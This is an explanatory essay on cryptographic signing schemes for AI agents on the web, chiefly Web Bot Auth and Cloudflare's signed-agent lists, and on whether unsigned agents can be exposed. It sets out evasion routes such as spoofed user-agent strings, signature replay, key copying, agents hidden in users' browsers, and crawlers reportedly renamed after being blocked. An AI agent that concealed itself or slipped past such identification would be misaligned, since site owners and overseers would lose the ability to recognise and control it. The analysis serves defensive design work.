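# Signed identity for AI agents on the web and in payments, and whether it exposes agents that do not declare themselves

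## How agents are identified online, and the argument from a missing signature

Signed identity methods let an AI agent prove, with a cryptographic signature, which company or person runs it. An agent is software in which an AI model chooses the next action towards a goal, such as which page to open or what to buy. The company or person that runs the agent is its operator and holds the signing key. Since 2025, web infrastructure companies, AI laboratories and card networks have built several of these methods, mainly to counter fraud and impersonation. For example, a shop that receives an order from software claiming to be OpenAI's agent would want to check that the order really came from OpenAI.

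The same signatures might also help expose covert agents. A declared agent's requests or payments carry a verifiable mark that names its operator or identifies it as an agent. An undeclared agent carries no such mark, for whatever reason; a small operator, for example, may not have added one yet. A covert agent is an undeclared agent whose operator intends it to stay hidden. If nearly all legitimate agents declared themselves, covert ones might be easier to find among the rest. However, the schemes' designers were trying to prevent fraud, so this second use is an inference and needs a separate argument.

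### What a website receives

A request for a web page comes from a network address (the IP address) and begins with a few lines of text called headers. One header, User-Agent, names the software that sent the request. After several requests from the same visitor, the website's owner can also observe its behaviour, including which pages it requests, in what order and how fast.

The program that sends the request writes its own User-Agent string. In examples from MDN, a reference for web developers, a command-line download tool sends just "curl/7.64.1", while Microsoft's Edge browser sends a long string that lists Mozilla, AppleWebKit, Chrome and Safari before Edge. A program can also send another program's string. Srinivasan (2026) points out in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* that any scraper can claim to be Chrome or Google's search crawler, Googlebot. AI agents often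 send Chrome's string too. In May 2025, Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, attributed this to the lack of a clear way for a semi-automated browser to identify itself. For many agents the string is partly accurate, because they work by controlling a real copy of Chrome.

A visitor's IP address is harder to fake than the name it gives, because the server sends its answer to that address. The reference site http.dev describes two checks that rely on this, both documented by Google and Bing. A website can look up the host name for the visitor's address, then look up that name to see whether it leads back to the same address. Or it can compare the address with the ranges that the search company publishes. Either check shows whether a visitor calling itself Googlebot really is.

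Neither address lists nor domain checks help with a visitor that doesn't identify itself as a bot. In Cloudflare's documented procedure, the bot's owner supplies the address list or the domain, so the method covers only operators who want their bots recognized. An agent that sends Chrome's user-agent string from an unlisted address looks the same in this test as a person using Chrome. Address lists can be unreliable even for operators who want recognition, because several companies can share an address at a hosting provider, privacy services put many users behind one address, and the ranges change as providers rearrange their machines.

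The other old tool is robots.txt, a text file in which a website lists the paths that automated visitors should leave alone. Martijn Koster devised it in 1994, and *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, specified it as an internet standard in 2022. It is meant for crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page and collect what they find. A crawler picks its own name, fetches the file and obeys the rules listed under that name or, if there are none, any rules for all crawlers. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* says that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The file does not stop a crawler that ignores it or takes a new name after a website bans the old one. Srinivasan mentions reports that two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, renamed their crawlers once the old names were on blocklists.

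Behaviour is the one source of information that does not depend on the visitor's cooperation. Programs differ in the order of their headers and in the opening message of an encrypted connection, so a program that falsely identifies itself as Googlebot tends to send headers or an opening message that do not match Googlebot's. CAPTCHAs look for signs of a person by asking the visitor to solve a puzzle or by tracking how the mouse moves. These methods produce a guess about the type of visitor, with some rate of error, but do not identify it by name.

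### What a signature adds

A signature is a value that someone computes with a private key and that anyone with the matching public key can check. Small numbers are enough to show the trick. An operator publishes the pair (33, 3) as its public key and keeps the number 7 to itself. To sign the message 4, it raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

4⁷ = 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16

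It sends the message 4 with the signature 16. The verifier (the website, network or security company that checks the signature) raises 16 to the power 3 and divides by the same 33:

16³ = 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4

The remainder is 4, which matches the message. If somebody changes the message to 5 in transit but leaves the signature as 16, the calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. Making a valid signature for 5 requires the secret number 7, which the verifier never needs to know. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the 7. Real keys use enormous numbers, or different mathematics that also makes signatures easy to check but the secret hard to work out.

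On the web, the signed message is a short statement, such as the name of the website and the times between which the signature is valid. The operator publishes its public keys in a file called the key directory, which every website can use to check the signature. Cloudflare considers the alternative, agreeing a separate secret with each website, impractical at scale. Web Bot Auth, the draft standard that Meunier and Major are working on in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), uses such signatures for automated web requests. Srinivasan compares the change to the difference between a man in a police costume and an officer whose badge you can look up in a database.

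A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed a particular message. A website cannot tell from a missing signature alone whether a request came from an agent or a person, because the browsers people use do not sign their requests this way.

### Who may be at the other end

Five kinds of client matter here. The table gives the usual case for each, and there are exceptions to every row.

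| Client | What chooses the next request | Address the website receives | User-Agent string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a browser | The person | Home, office or mobile network | The browser's |
| Scripted bot | A fixed program | Often a rented server | The tool's name, or a copied browser string |
| Crawler | A program that follows links | The operator's servers, often on a published list | The crawler's own name |
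| Cloud-hosted agent | An AI model | A data centre | Often Chrome's, sometimes with the agent's name added |
| Agent in the user's own browser | An AI model | The user's own | The browser's |

A crawler that gathers text for an AI company is not an agent in this sense, because no model is deciding what to do next. Crawlers and agents also tend to work for different people. Cloudflare's post on signed agents contrasts a bot that does one job for the company that owns it with an agent that a user has asked to book the best return flight to New York next month. Such agents often run in a remote browser from a firm such as Browserbase, so their requests come from a data centre. Google-Agent is unusually easy to identify. According to http.dev, it runs on Google's own infrastructure, acts on users' requests, puts its name in the User-Agent string and uses IP addresses that Google publishes separately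 from those of its crawlers.

An agent in the user's browser is much harder to identify. It works from the user's IP address, possibly in accounts the user has already logged in to, and its entries in the last two columns of the table are identical to the person's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, notes that agents' actions are often indistinguishable from their users'. Agents that operate the visual interface also bypass the permission checks that companies have built into their APIs, the interfaces meant for software.

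### Four claims that "identity" runs together

Suppose an agent buys a plane ticket. The airline might want proof of any of four things:

1. who operates the software;
2. whether an AI model is acting, as opposed to a person or a fixed script;
3. whom it acts for;
4. what that person has allowed it to do.

A website can easily have one of these facts without the others. A company can sign its crawler's requests just as it signs its agent's, so the signature identifies the operator without showing whether a model is acting. A login can also identify a person without showing that software is using it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a physician's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and opens every record, including a video assessment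 that the text-only agent cannot process, and the agent produces a diagnosis anyway.

Permission is another separate question. A user could paste card details into an agent's instructions and tell it to keep to a budget, but the airline would see only a working card, not the budget. South and colleagues want the limit expressed in a form the booking service can enforce. Under their goal, which they call authenticated delegation, outsiders should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the action at hand. In standard terms, *authentication* confirms who someone is and *authorization* determines what they may do.

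Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) observe in *AI Identity* that a credential verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. They also divide the first two claims more finely than most writers do, separating the trained model, the configured agent and the specific process running on a machine.

A Web Bot Auth signature is mainly evidence for the first claim, but someone looking for covert agents mostly cares about the second, whether a model is acting at all.

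### Where the idea came from

The early proposals were concerned more with oversight than with shopping. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) assessed three measures for learning who uses AI agents, and where, why and how: identifiers on an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. For a request to an online service, the identifier could be a simple header, and the service could refuse agents that lacked one. They acknowledged that people can download a model and run an agent on their own hardware, with no company in between to add the identifier, and that a malicious user might do so to avoid detection. They suggested that services enforce the use of identifiers, since an agent needs banks, shops and websites to get anything done. An agent might still get around this by using a service the way a person does, so they also raised the possibility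 of tools that detect disguised AI activity, and of proof of human identity for high-risk actions.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) noted that any attacker can mimic a bare name. An attacker might also alter an ID in transit, forge one in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong agent. They proposed digital signatures to prevent forgery. They were fairly lenient towards agents with no ID, saying that a financial service might limit how fast such agents can make requests but should still let them in. They came close to the argument from a missing signature when they suggested that a website could demand an ID from any visitor that fails a CAPTCHA-like test, and restrict the service if the visitor doesn't provide one. The missing ID counts against visitors only after the behavioural test has picked them out as likely machines.

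In January 2025, Chan, Wei and colleagues widened the proposal in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They compared the link between an agent and a legally responsible person to a car's licence plate and the registry behind it. They stressed that the identity need not be public, since access could be limited to authorised parties, for example for legal action. They also proposed agent channels, which would keep agents' traffic at a service separate from other traffic. They conceded that agent IDs are useful only if other parties can recognise them. In the same month, South and colleagues developed a way to handle delegation by extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols for logins and for permissions such as an app's access to your calendar.

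Some later research tries to identify agents without advance registration. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a method in which an authority places distinctive text, called a "canary", where the agent will read it. The AI vendor then searches its own systems for that text to trace the agent's owner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes infrastructure for identifying agents as increasingly important for security and monitoring, and infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour as less mature.

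### The argument in five premises

The argument from a missing signature uses two more terms. *Coverage* is the share of legitimate agent activity that is declared. A *flag* is a decision to send a session or a payment for further checking, and it is not a finding of wrongdoing. The argument then needs all of the following:

1. **Legitimate agents can sign.** Their operators have access to keys and to software that uses them, and this includes people who run agents on their own machines.
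2. **Nearly all of them do.** Coverage is close to complete.
3. **Unsigned agents are still recognisable as agents.** Something other than the signature, presumably behaviour, distinguishes them from people and from ordinary scripts.
4. **The resulting flags are few enough to check.** That count includes the false positives, meaning flags on people or on anything else that is not the target of the search.
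5. **A check can settle the case.** Whoever follows up a flag can find out what the visitor was and who ran it.

If all five premises hold, an agent without a signature would be rare and worth investigating. If the second fails, many honest operators who never signed get flagged. If the third fails, a covert agent passes for a person and nobody flags it. If only the fifth fails, investigators have a short list of suspicious sessions but cannot resolve any of them.

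Evidence on each premise comes from the signing schemes companies now run on the web and in payments, disputes over agents that did not declare themselves, and measurements of how often websites recognise such agents. It also comes from telephone calls, email and shipping, where people have relied on declared identity for much longer.

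## Web Bot Auth: how an agent signs a web request

Web Bot Auth adds a few rules to an older standard, *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421, published in 2024), which lets a program sign selected parts of a web message. A signature over the whole message would break easily, because requests often pass through proxies that add, drop or rewrite headers. *Signing HTTP Messages* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2020), an early draft of that standard, was already designed with such changes in mind. Web Bot Auth specifies the details for automated visitors, such as which parts they must sign and where a website finds their keys. It is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

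### One request from start to finish

Meunier and Major include test data so that programmers can check their software. In one example, an agent sends a request to example.com, and its operator publishes its keys at signature-agent.test. The agent adds three headers to the request, shown here with a simpler label, "bot", and with dots in place of the long values:

```
Signature-Agent: bot="https://signature-agent.test"
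Signature-Input: bot=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="bot")
    ;created=1735689600
    ;keyid="poqkLGiy...38r0U"
    ;alg="ed25519"
    ;expires=4889289600
    ;nonce="n9p433xm...auiA=="
    ;tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: bot=:...:
```

Signature-Agent gives the address where the operator publishes its public keys. Signature-Input lists what the agent signed and under what conditions. Signature holds the signature itself, 64 bytes encoded as text. One request can carry several signatures, so each has a label that shows which entries belong together. The label used here, "bot", is arbitrary.

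The brackets in Signature-Input contain the *covered components*, the parts of the request that the agent signed. The first, `@authority`, is the name of the website, here example.com. An agent may sign `@target-uri`, the full address of the page, instead. The second covered component is the Signature-Agent entry itself, so nobody can swap in another operator's address without breaking the signature. After the brackets come the parameters:

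| Parameter | Value in the example | Purpose | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| created | 1 January 2025 | When the agent made the signature | Yes |
| expires | December 2124 | When the signature stops being valid | Yes |
| keyid | poqkLGiy...38r0U | Which key made the signature | Yes |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Separates these signatures from ones made for other purposes | Yes |
| alg | ed25519 | The signing method | No |
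| nonce | A random value | Helps a website notice a copied signature | No |

The headers give times as seconds since the start of 1970. The expiry date is almost a century away so that this test data keeps working. For real signatures, Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours.

The agent's software now puts together the text that it will sign, which RFC 9421 calls the *signature base*. There is one line for each covered component, then a last line that repeats the contents of Signature-Input:

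```
"@authority": example.com
"signature-agent";key="bot": "https://signature-agent.test"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="bot");created=...
```

The software signs exactly these characters with the private key. It doesn't send the signature base, because the website can rebuild it from the request. When the request arrives, the website (or the company that filters its traffic) does the following:

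1. It reads the three headers and checks the tag and the dates.
2. It looks in its own store for a key with this keyid that it previously got from signature-agent.test. If it has none, it fetches the key directory from a fixed path on that domain, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`.
3. It rebuilds the signature base from the request it received, with its own name on the first line.
4. It checks the signature against that text, using the public key.

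The directory for this example contains a single key:

```
{"keys": [{
    "kty": "OKP",
    "crv": "Ed25519",
    "kid": "poqkLGiy...38r0U",
    "x": "JrQLj5P_...5D0bs",
    "use": "sig"
}]}
```

The "x" field holds the public key. The "kid" field matches the keyid in the request, "kty" and "crv" give the type of key, and "use" marks it as a key for signatures. An operator can also add the dates between which the key is valid.

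If example.com's owner copied the three headers and sent them to another shop, posing as the agent, the check would fail because the other shop would put its own name on the first line of the signature base.

Meunier and Major want websites to distinguish three results. A request is *verified* if everything matches and *invalid* if the signature or the dates are wrong. It is *unverified* if the website can't decide, for example because the operator's directory is offline. Such an outage can affect all of the operator's agents at many websites at once, so Meunier and Major caution against treating a failed directory fetch as a sign of malice.

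The fetch also creates a small security problem, because the visitor chooses the address in Signature-Agent. An attacker could make the website's server send requests to machines inside its private network. Meunier and Major recommend that websites block private addresses and limit the size and duration of each fetch. They also forbid websites from following redirects.

### Why a website needs both the address and the key

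The keyid is a *thumbprint* of the public key, not a name the operator chooses. Anyone can compute it by writing the key's main fields in a fixed order and running the text through the SHA-256 hash function. Two different keys will practically never share a thumbprint, so a website can recompute it to catch a mislabelled key. The draft's example of the directory format lists the same public key as the test data above under a different "kid", so at least one of the two labels is wrong.

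However, a thumbprint changes whenever the key does. In the drafts before August 2026, websites identified an operator by its key, so they would not have recognised an operator that replaced its key. Meunier and Major then based the identity on the address from which the website fetched the key. An operator can now *rotate* its keys by publishing the new one beside the old one and later removing the old one. Websites still recognise the operator because the address stays the same.

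A website must look up a stored key by both its thumbprint and the address in Signature-Agent. Otherwise, Mallory could impersonate a bank. She publishes her key at mallory.example and sends a signed request that gives that address, and the website stores her key under its thumbprint. She then signs a second request with the same key but puts bank.example in Signature-Agent. If the website searches by thumbprint alone, it finds Mallory's key, confirms the signature and records a visit from the bank. The bank can't notice or prevent this, because the website never fetches the bank's directory. If the website searches by both thumbprint and address, it finds no entry for bank.example with this key, fetches the bank's directory and sees that the key isn't there.

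At a meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland raised the related problem that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own address (IETF minutes, 2025). Mallory can't sign anything with a copied public key, but she might use it to claim somebody else's traffic as her own. The current draft makes this difficult, because every signed request must include the operator's address, and the signature must cover it. Meunier and Major also recommend that the operator sign the directory with each key in it, and that each signature cover the directory's domain. Mallory could copy the bank's keys but couldn't produce these signatures for mallory.example. A website may skip this proof if it fetches the directory directly, but needs it if the keys come from a third party's list and it wants to attribute requests to the operator's address.

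### Stolen keys and copied signatures

Web Bot Auth has no *revocation*, a way for an operator to tell websites immediately that a key is no longer valid. The operator can only remove the key from its directory and wait. Websites store the directory to avoid fetching it for every request, and the draft's sample directory lets them keep it for one day. If a website fetched the directory at noon and the operator removed a stolen key at one o'clock, the website could keep accepting that key for another 23 hours.

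Meunier and Major call short signature lifetimes the only faster remedy. But these lifetimes help less against a stolen key than against a stolen signature, because a thief with the key can make new signatures until the website refreshes its copy of the directory.

The more common risk is a *replay*, in which someone copies a signature and reuses it. If an agent signs only `@authority`, the signature ties the request to a website but not to a page or an action. Suppose an agent requests a product page from a shop, and someone finds the three signature headers in a proxy's log. Until the signature expires, that person can attach the same headers to an order for a television, and the shop will attribute the order to the agent's operator.

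An agent can limit how a copied signature can be reused by also signing the method (whether the request fetches a page or submits something), the path or parts of the query. But a signature over the full address fails if a proxy reorders the query. A signature that changes with every request also takes more bytes than a repeated one, which header compression can send once and then refer back to.

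A nonce gives stronger protection against replay, because a website can record each one and refuse to accept it twice. On a large website, all the servers would have to share that record and update it at the same instant. In August 2026, Meunier and Major still recommended that agents include a nonce. The September draft leaves the use of nonces to RFC 9421 and each website's policy.

The signature also does not protect the body of a request, which usually carries the contents of a form or an order. To protect the body, an agent must add a hash of it in another header, Content-Digest, and sign that header. Meunier and Major made this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and because an agent would have to hold the whole body in memory to hash it before sending. This choice is sensible for crawlers but suits shopping agents less well, since a change to the body could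 change what they buy. That matters because Visa uses the same signature format for card purchases.

### What a valid signature proves

Meunier and Major define the result narrowly: "a holder of a key that URL publishes signed the covered message". Even the link to a domain depends on where the operator publishes its keys. The default directory is at a path that web standards reserve for the domain's operator, so a key there has that operator's backing. The draft also allows keys at other addresses, and on a site that hosts many users' pages, one of those users might control such an address.

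A signature tied to a domain such as signature-agent.test also doesn't show who registered the domain or whether they are honest. Nor does it identify the user or show what the user allowed. When an agent works through a remote browser, both can sign the same request, but the browser's signature shows only that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it.

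The signature also doesn't show that an AI model is acting. Meunier and Major use "agent" for any program that sends signed requests, even the download tool curl. The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, covers search crawlers, web archivers, link checkers, AI training crawlers and agents that act for users, all of which would use the same tag. The charter also rules out defining a vocabulary for what bots intend to do, so a website needs another source to tell whether a signing key belongs to a crawler or an agent.

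Signing reduces privacy for people who run agents on their own machines. They need a domain and somewhere to publish a directory, and a key that only one person uses can help websites track that person. In August, Meunier and Major prohibited keys tied to a specific human. The September draft replaces the prohibition with a warning about tracking. This makes it easier for individuals to sign, but some may still prefer not to.

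### What a missing signature means

The designers don't claim that their protocol exposes bots that don't sign their requests. The IETF charter excludes from its scope techniques for telling non-participating bots from other visitors. Meunier and Major write that a website learns nothing about the sender from a missing signature, and that their document gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently.

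Only automated visitors sign, so a missing signature makes a visitor a little more likely to be a person.

If a visitor's behaviour suggests a program, the website can ask for a signature. Under the draft, it may refuse the request with the error code 403 and add a header, Accept-Signature, that describes the signature it wants. An honest agent with a key can then sign the request and try again. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes the same sequence, in which a site identifies bot-like traffic by its behaviour and restricts it unless the sender authenticates. But if the website mistakes a person using an ordinary browser for a bot, that person can't provide the signature any more than a covert agent can.

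### Why recognition depends on lists and reputation

Anyone with a domain can generate a key, publish a directory and start sending correctly signed requests in an afternoon. A scraper's operator can do this as easily as an AI company. On a first visit, the signature only allows the website to recognise the same visitor next time.

To learn anything more about a visitor, a website needs a record of the visitor's past behavior or a list from a source it trusts. A separate draft by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier describes registries that list the addresses of key directories, and companies such as Cloudflare keep their own approval lists.

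An established operator with a good reputation has a reason to protect its address. A bad reputation is easy to escape, though, because nothing stops an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and say that the protocol is for honest clients that want recognition. A website could distrust every new address, but this would also penalise honest newcomers. Daniel Gillmor made a similar complaint at the November 2025 meeting. According to the IETF minutes, he worried that the main effect would be a fast lane for well-resourced providers.

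### From Cloudflare's proposal to a working-group draft

Thibault Meunier at Cloudflare wrote the first drafts. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) reached its second version on 15 April 2025, a month before Cloudflare presented the idea to the public.

Cloudflare proposed an alternative at the same time, called request mTLS. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, normally requires only the website to prove its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, or mTLS, the visitor presents one too. The website has to ask for the visitor's certificate while setting up the connection, before it has seen the request, and asking everyone could bring up a confusing prompt in people's browsers. Request mTLS would let bots signal in their opening message that they have a certificate, so the website could ask only them.

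A certificate of this kind covers the whole connection, so an outsider couldn't use copied headers, and request bodies would be protected too. But many websites sit behind a company like Cloudflare, where the visitor's encrypted connection ends, so the website can't check the certificate itself. A signature in the headers can be passed on to the website and requires no changes to encryption software. The choice was still disputed in November 2025, when Brian Campbell argued that mTLS was better and less costly.

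The IETF approved the working group's charter on 23 October 2025 and set April 2026 as the date for sending the main specifications to its steering group, which approves standards. Less than two weeks later, at the November meeting in Montréal, several participants asked what problem the group was trying to solve, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations to discuss that question instead. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, acknowledged that many in the room disagreed with the charter.

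An objection raised at that meeting suggests that some legitimate agents may never sign. Gillmor imagined a bot from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products for shoppers, checking what prices a shop shows to an anonymous person. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it different prices, so it has a good reason to remain undeclared.

The group missed its April date. It adopted the draft by Meunier and Major on 1 September 2026, which means that the group now develops the text, but not that it has approved it. The steering group has yet to review it, and this version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it. Much had changed since the first drafts:

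| Point | Earlier drafts | Draft of 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent header | Optional | Required on every signed request |
| Basis of identity | The key | The address that publishes the key |
| Nonce | Agents should include one | Left to RFC 9421 and website policy |
| Key directory format | In a separate draft | In the same document |
| Unsigned requests | No guidance until August 2026 | No evidence about the sender |
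| Intended status | Informational, as late as June 2026 | Internet standard |

The group has also discussed a rival design by Rescorla and Barnes, which would let websites separate wanted from unwanted bots and limit their request rates without tying a request to a particular sender. The IETF (2026) agenda for 22 July gave each design 40 minutes. The rival design might appeal to some operators who object to naming themselves, but a website that found such a bot misbehaving would have no operator's name to follow up.

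## Who signs, who checks and who decides which agents are trusted

Anyone with a domain can sign, so someone has to decide which domains to trust. For many websites, Cloudflare does this. It checks the signatures on incoming requests, keeps a list of approved operators, and gives site owners controls to admit or block them.

### How an operator gets Cloudflare's approval

Cloudflare's older category is the *verified bot*. In January 2025, the *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, because Cloudflare looks for bots in a sample of its traffic and could miss a smaller one. The bot also needed a user-agent string that no other verified service used, and the websites it crawled had to consent, explicitly or implicitly. A search engine easily meets these conditions, but a small company whose agent books a few dozen trips a week probably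 doesn't make enough requests.

In August 2025, Cloudflare added a category called *signed agents*. According to Lee's *The age of agents*, an agent qualifies if it generally takes directions from an end user and not from a single company, if the platform it runs on signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and if it complies with Cloudflare's policy. Operators apply through a form and can say whether they want to be listed as a signed agent or a verified bot. Cloudflare's Browser Rendering is a remote browser that customers' software controls, so it counts as a signed agent. Cloudflare's URL Scanner uses the same browser to inspect web addresses, but Cloudflare decides where it goes, so it is a verified bot with its own signature.

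The category helps a website tell a crawler from an agent, which the signature alone does not do. But the category doesn't show that an AI model is acting, because a customer could run a fixed script in the same remote browser.

Cloudflare reviews each application and removes services that breach the requirements from its global allowlist. By November 2026 its directory had more than 800 entries and was receiving around 50 applications a week, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*. Cloudflare advises most websites to let verified bots and agents in.

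The site owner can ignore that advice. According to Cloudflare's *Changelog*, all customers have been able to set separate rules for search, agents and AI training since 1 July 2026, instead of a single switch for AI bots. If a bot has several purposes, the strictest rule applies. According to Itdaily's *Cloudflare introduces new rules for managing AI bots*, a website that blocks training therefore also blocks Googlebot unless the owner has changed that setting, even though the same visits feed Google's search results. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced further controls for personal agents in November, and owners can now apply rules to a single page, such as one that carries advertisements.

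Approval therefore doesn't guarantee entry, and signing makes an agent easier to block. Some large companies want to block agents; JPMorgan Chase stopped outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts in October 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026). An honest operator who sees such cases may decide not to sign.

### Registries and agent cards

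The draft by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier would let other people keep registries too. Each registry is a plain text file, and PPC Land gives the address of ChatGPT's key directory as a sample entry. A website can import several registries, and Cloudflare has published demonstration code that does this for Caddy, a web server. A newspaper association, for example, could publish a registry of the agents its members accept, and no member would need to be a Cloudflare customer.

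A website can't learn much about an operator from an address, so the draft also describes a Signature Agent Card, a file in which the operator states who it is, how to reach it and what its agent is for. The card saves the website some searching. But a dishonest operator can lie in it, so the website still needs a registry that checks its entries or its own experience with the operator.

### Which operators sign

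Most of the dates below come from Lee's post and Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). They show when a source reported or announced signing, which may be later than the first signed request.

| Operator | Agent or browser | Reported by | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Browser Rendering | May 2025 | Signs since Web Bot Auth's launch |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | August 2025 | In Cloudflare's first group of signed agents |
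| Browserbase and Anchor Browser | Remote browsers for other companies' agents | August 2025 | In the same group |
| Block | Goose, an open-source agent | August 2025 | In the same group, though Block designed it to run locally |
| Amazon | Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents | April 2026 | Cloudflare names Amazon's cloud business as a signer |
| Google | Google-Agent | April 2026 | Some requests only |

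Google keeps the older checks on IP addresses and host names as the default way to recognise Google-Agent, so a website that rejected every unsigned Google-Agent request as fake would turn away genuine ones.

A browser-hosting company's signature can cover the agents of many customers. A signature from Browserbase, for example, shows that a request came through Browserbase, and the website has to trust Browserbase to choose and supervise its customers. Browserbase overstated this when it said that Web Bot Auth will let it assert its customers' good intentions "in a cryptographically secure way".

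More operators may start signing their agents' requests. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service AI, are writing the Personal Agent Protocol, a set of rules for how an agent introduces itself to a business. Search Engine Journal's *Businesses Treat Your AI Agent 3 Different Ways* reports that on 30 October 2026 they added a recommendation to sign with Web Bot Auth. Meta's agent, Muse, had started signing some requests earlier that month. Over 40 companies are helping with the protocol, but on 1 November its website listed no business that used it with customers.

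Akamai and HUMAN, which also protect websites from unwanted traffic, verify these signatures as Cloudflare does. Edge Network, a smaller company, offers a service that takes the signature headers a website forwards and returns the agent's domain and whether the signature is valid. Its documentation includes a sample rule that comes very close to inferring concealment from a missing signature. The rule handles verified agents first, then admits as a person any other visitor with a score of 40 or more. It blocks the rest, which a comment in the code describes as "automation that refused to identify itself". Some of that automation may have had no key to sign with, and a covert agent that behaves enough like a person to score 40 gets in without a signature.

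None of this shows what share of legitimate agent traffic is signed, which is the figure the argument depends on. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to its customers' sites is automated, but that total includes crawlers and scripts as well as agents, and unsigned traffic as well as signed. Cloudflare can count signed requests fairly easily. The total for legitimate agents is harder to count because it includes agents that don't sign, and somebody has to recognise those first.

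Rough indications of agent use differ widely. In a poll of 2,026 American adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company, 68 percent said they use an AI agent for a personal task at least once a week, according to Biometric Update. Yet DoorDash's chief executive put the total number of orders from outside agents at "maybe several hundred", Search Engine Journal reports, in a quarter when the company handled 993 million orders. People in the poll may have counted chatbots as agents, and most personal tasks aren't food orders. DoorDash can also count only the agents it recognises.

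### Agents on the user's own machine

A remote agent's operator can keep the signing key on its own servers, but an agent running on a user's laptop has to get its signatures some other way, and every option has a serious drawback.

Suppose a company gives a desktop agent to a million people and includes its signing key in the program. Any of them can copy the key. A scraper could then sign as that company, and every check would succeed. The company could replace the key, but the new one would have to go into every copy of the program, where the scraper could find it again.

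The company could instead keep the key on a server and have each copy of the agent request a signature before it contacts a website. Nobody could then copy the key. But the company can't easily tell whether a request comes from the original program or one the user has modified, and it would learn which websites each person's agent visits. Separate keys for every user avoid a shared secret but bring back the tracking problem, and a website's operator has no reason to trust an unfamiliar key.

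Special hardware could help by attesting that a device runs unmodified software. Cloudflare warns that requiring such hardware would exclude older devices and their owners.

A Block engineer quoted by Lee welcomes Web Bot Auth as a way for websites to trust Goose. But the reason Lee gives for including the first group of signed agents is that customers use the agents' *remote* browsers. She doesn't explain how a copy of Goose on a laptop would sign, so Goose isn't evidence that anybody has solved that problem.

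It is doubtful that a whole class of legitimate agents can sign. Many will instead log in with the customer's password and one-time code, and Help Net Security notes that the session then contains no record that an agent was involved.

### Whether approval lists create gatekeepers

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* welcomes signatures but objects to how Cloudflare decides which signed agents to trust. To get on Cloudflare's list, an operator has to apply, comply with a policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, and Cloudflare removes it if that traffic drops off. This could keep a new operator off the list, because websites that block unlisted agents also prevent it from reaching the minimum volume.

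Bright Data's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* argues that public data must stay public. Bright Data sells access to web data, so blocking hurts its business. Cloudflare isn't neutral either. Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* points out that Cloudflare both protects websites from agents and hosts agents. Cloudflare also sells site owners the means to charge for access.

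Cloudflare replies that no single gatekeeper should control who participates. It proposes judging new methods by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device or browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. Web Bot Auth passes this test because anyone can publish a key without Cloudflare's permission and any website can check a signature. The registry format also lets websites choose another list. Descope, which sells login software, relies on documents that agents publish about themselves and requires no advance registration.

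The reply is right about the protocol, but being on the list that the most websites already use is still an advantage. An operator that is not on that list has to persuade websites one at a time. It can still sign, and so count as declared, but it has little reason to do so if websites block its agent anyway.

A shop can also set up its own way to identify agents. In October 2026, Walmart announced Agent Profiles, which give each agent a separate profile inside the customer's account. The customer approves every purchase or sets a spending limit, such as $50. Walmart can then tell the agent's orders from the customer's, at least when the agent uses its profile rather than the customer's login.

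### Privacy and the trilemma

A signature on every request could also be used to track people across the web. This hardly matters for a search crawler, since the company behind it expects websites to recognise it. But Cloudflare sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them, and thinks both need anonymity.

A signature from a large platform identifies only the platform, not which of its many users is visiting. The more people share one signature, the less a website can do about one who misbehaves. Some systems also let users choose how much to reveal. Fortune (2026) describes a Cloudflare identity that people can assign to their agents, with an option to stay pseudonymous.

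Cloudflare describes the conflict as a *trilemma*. A system for controlling access can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of the three at once:

| Combination | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | The web by default | A blocked visitor can come back under a new identity |
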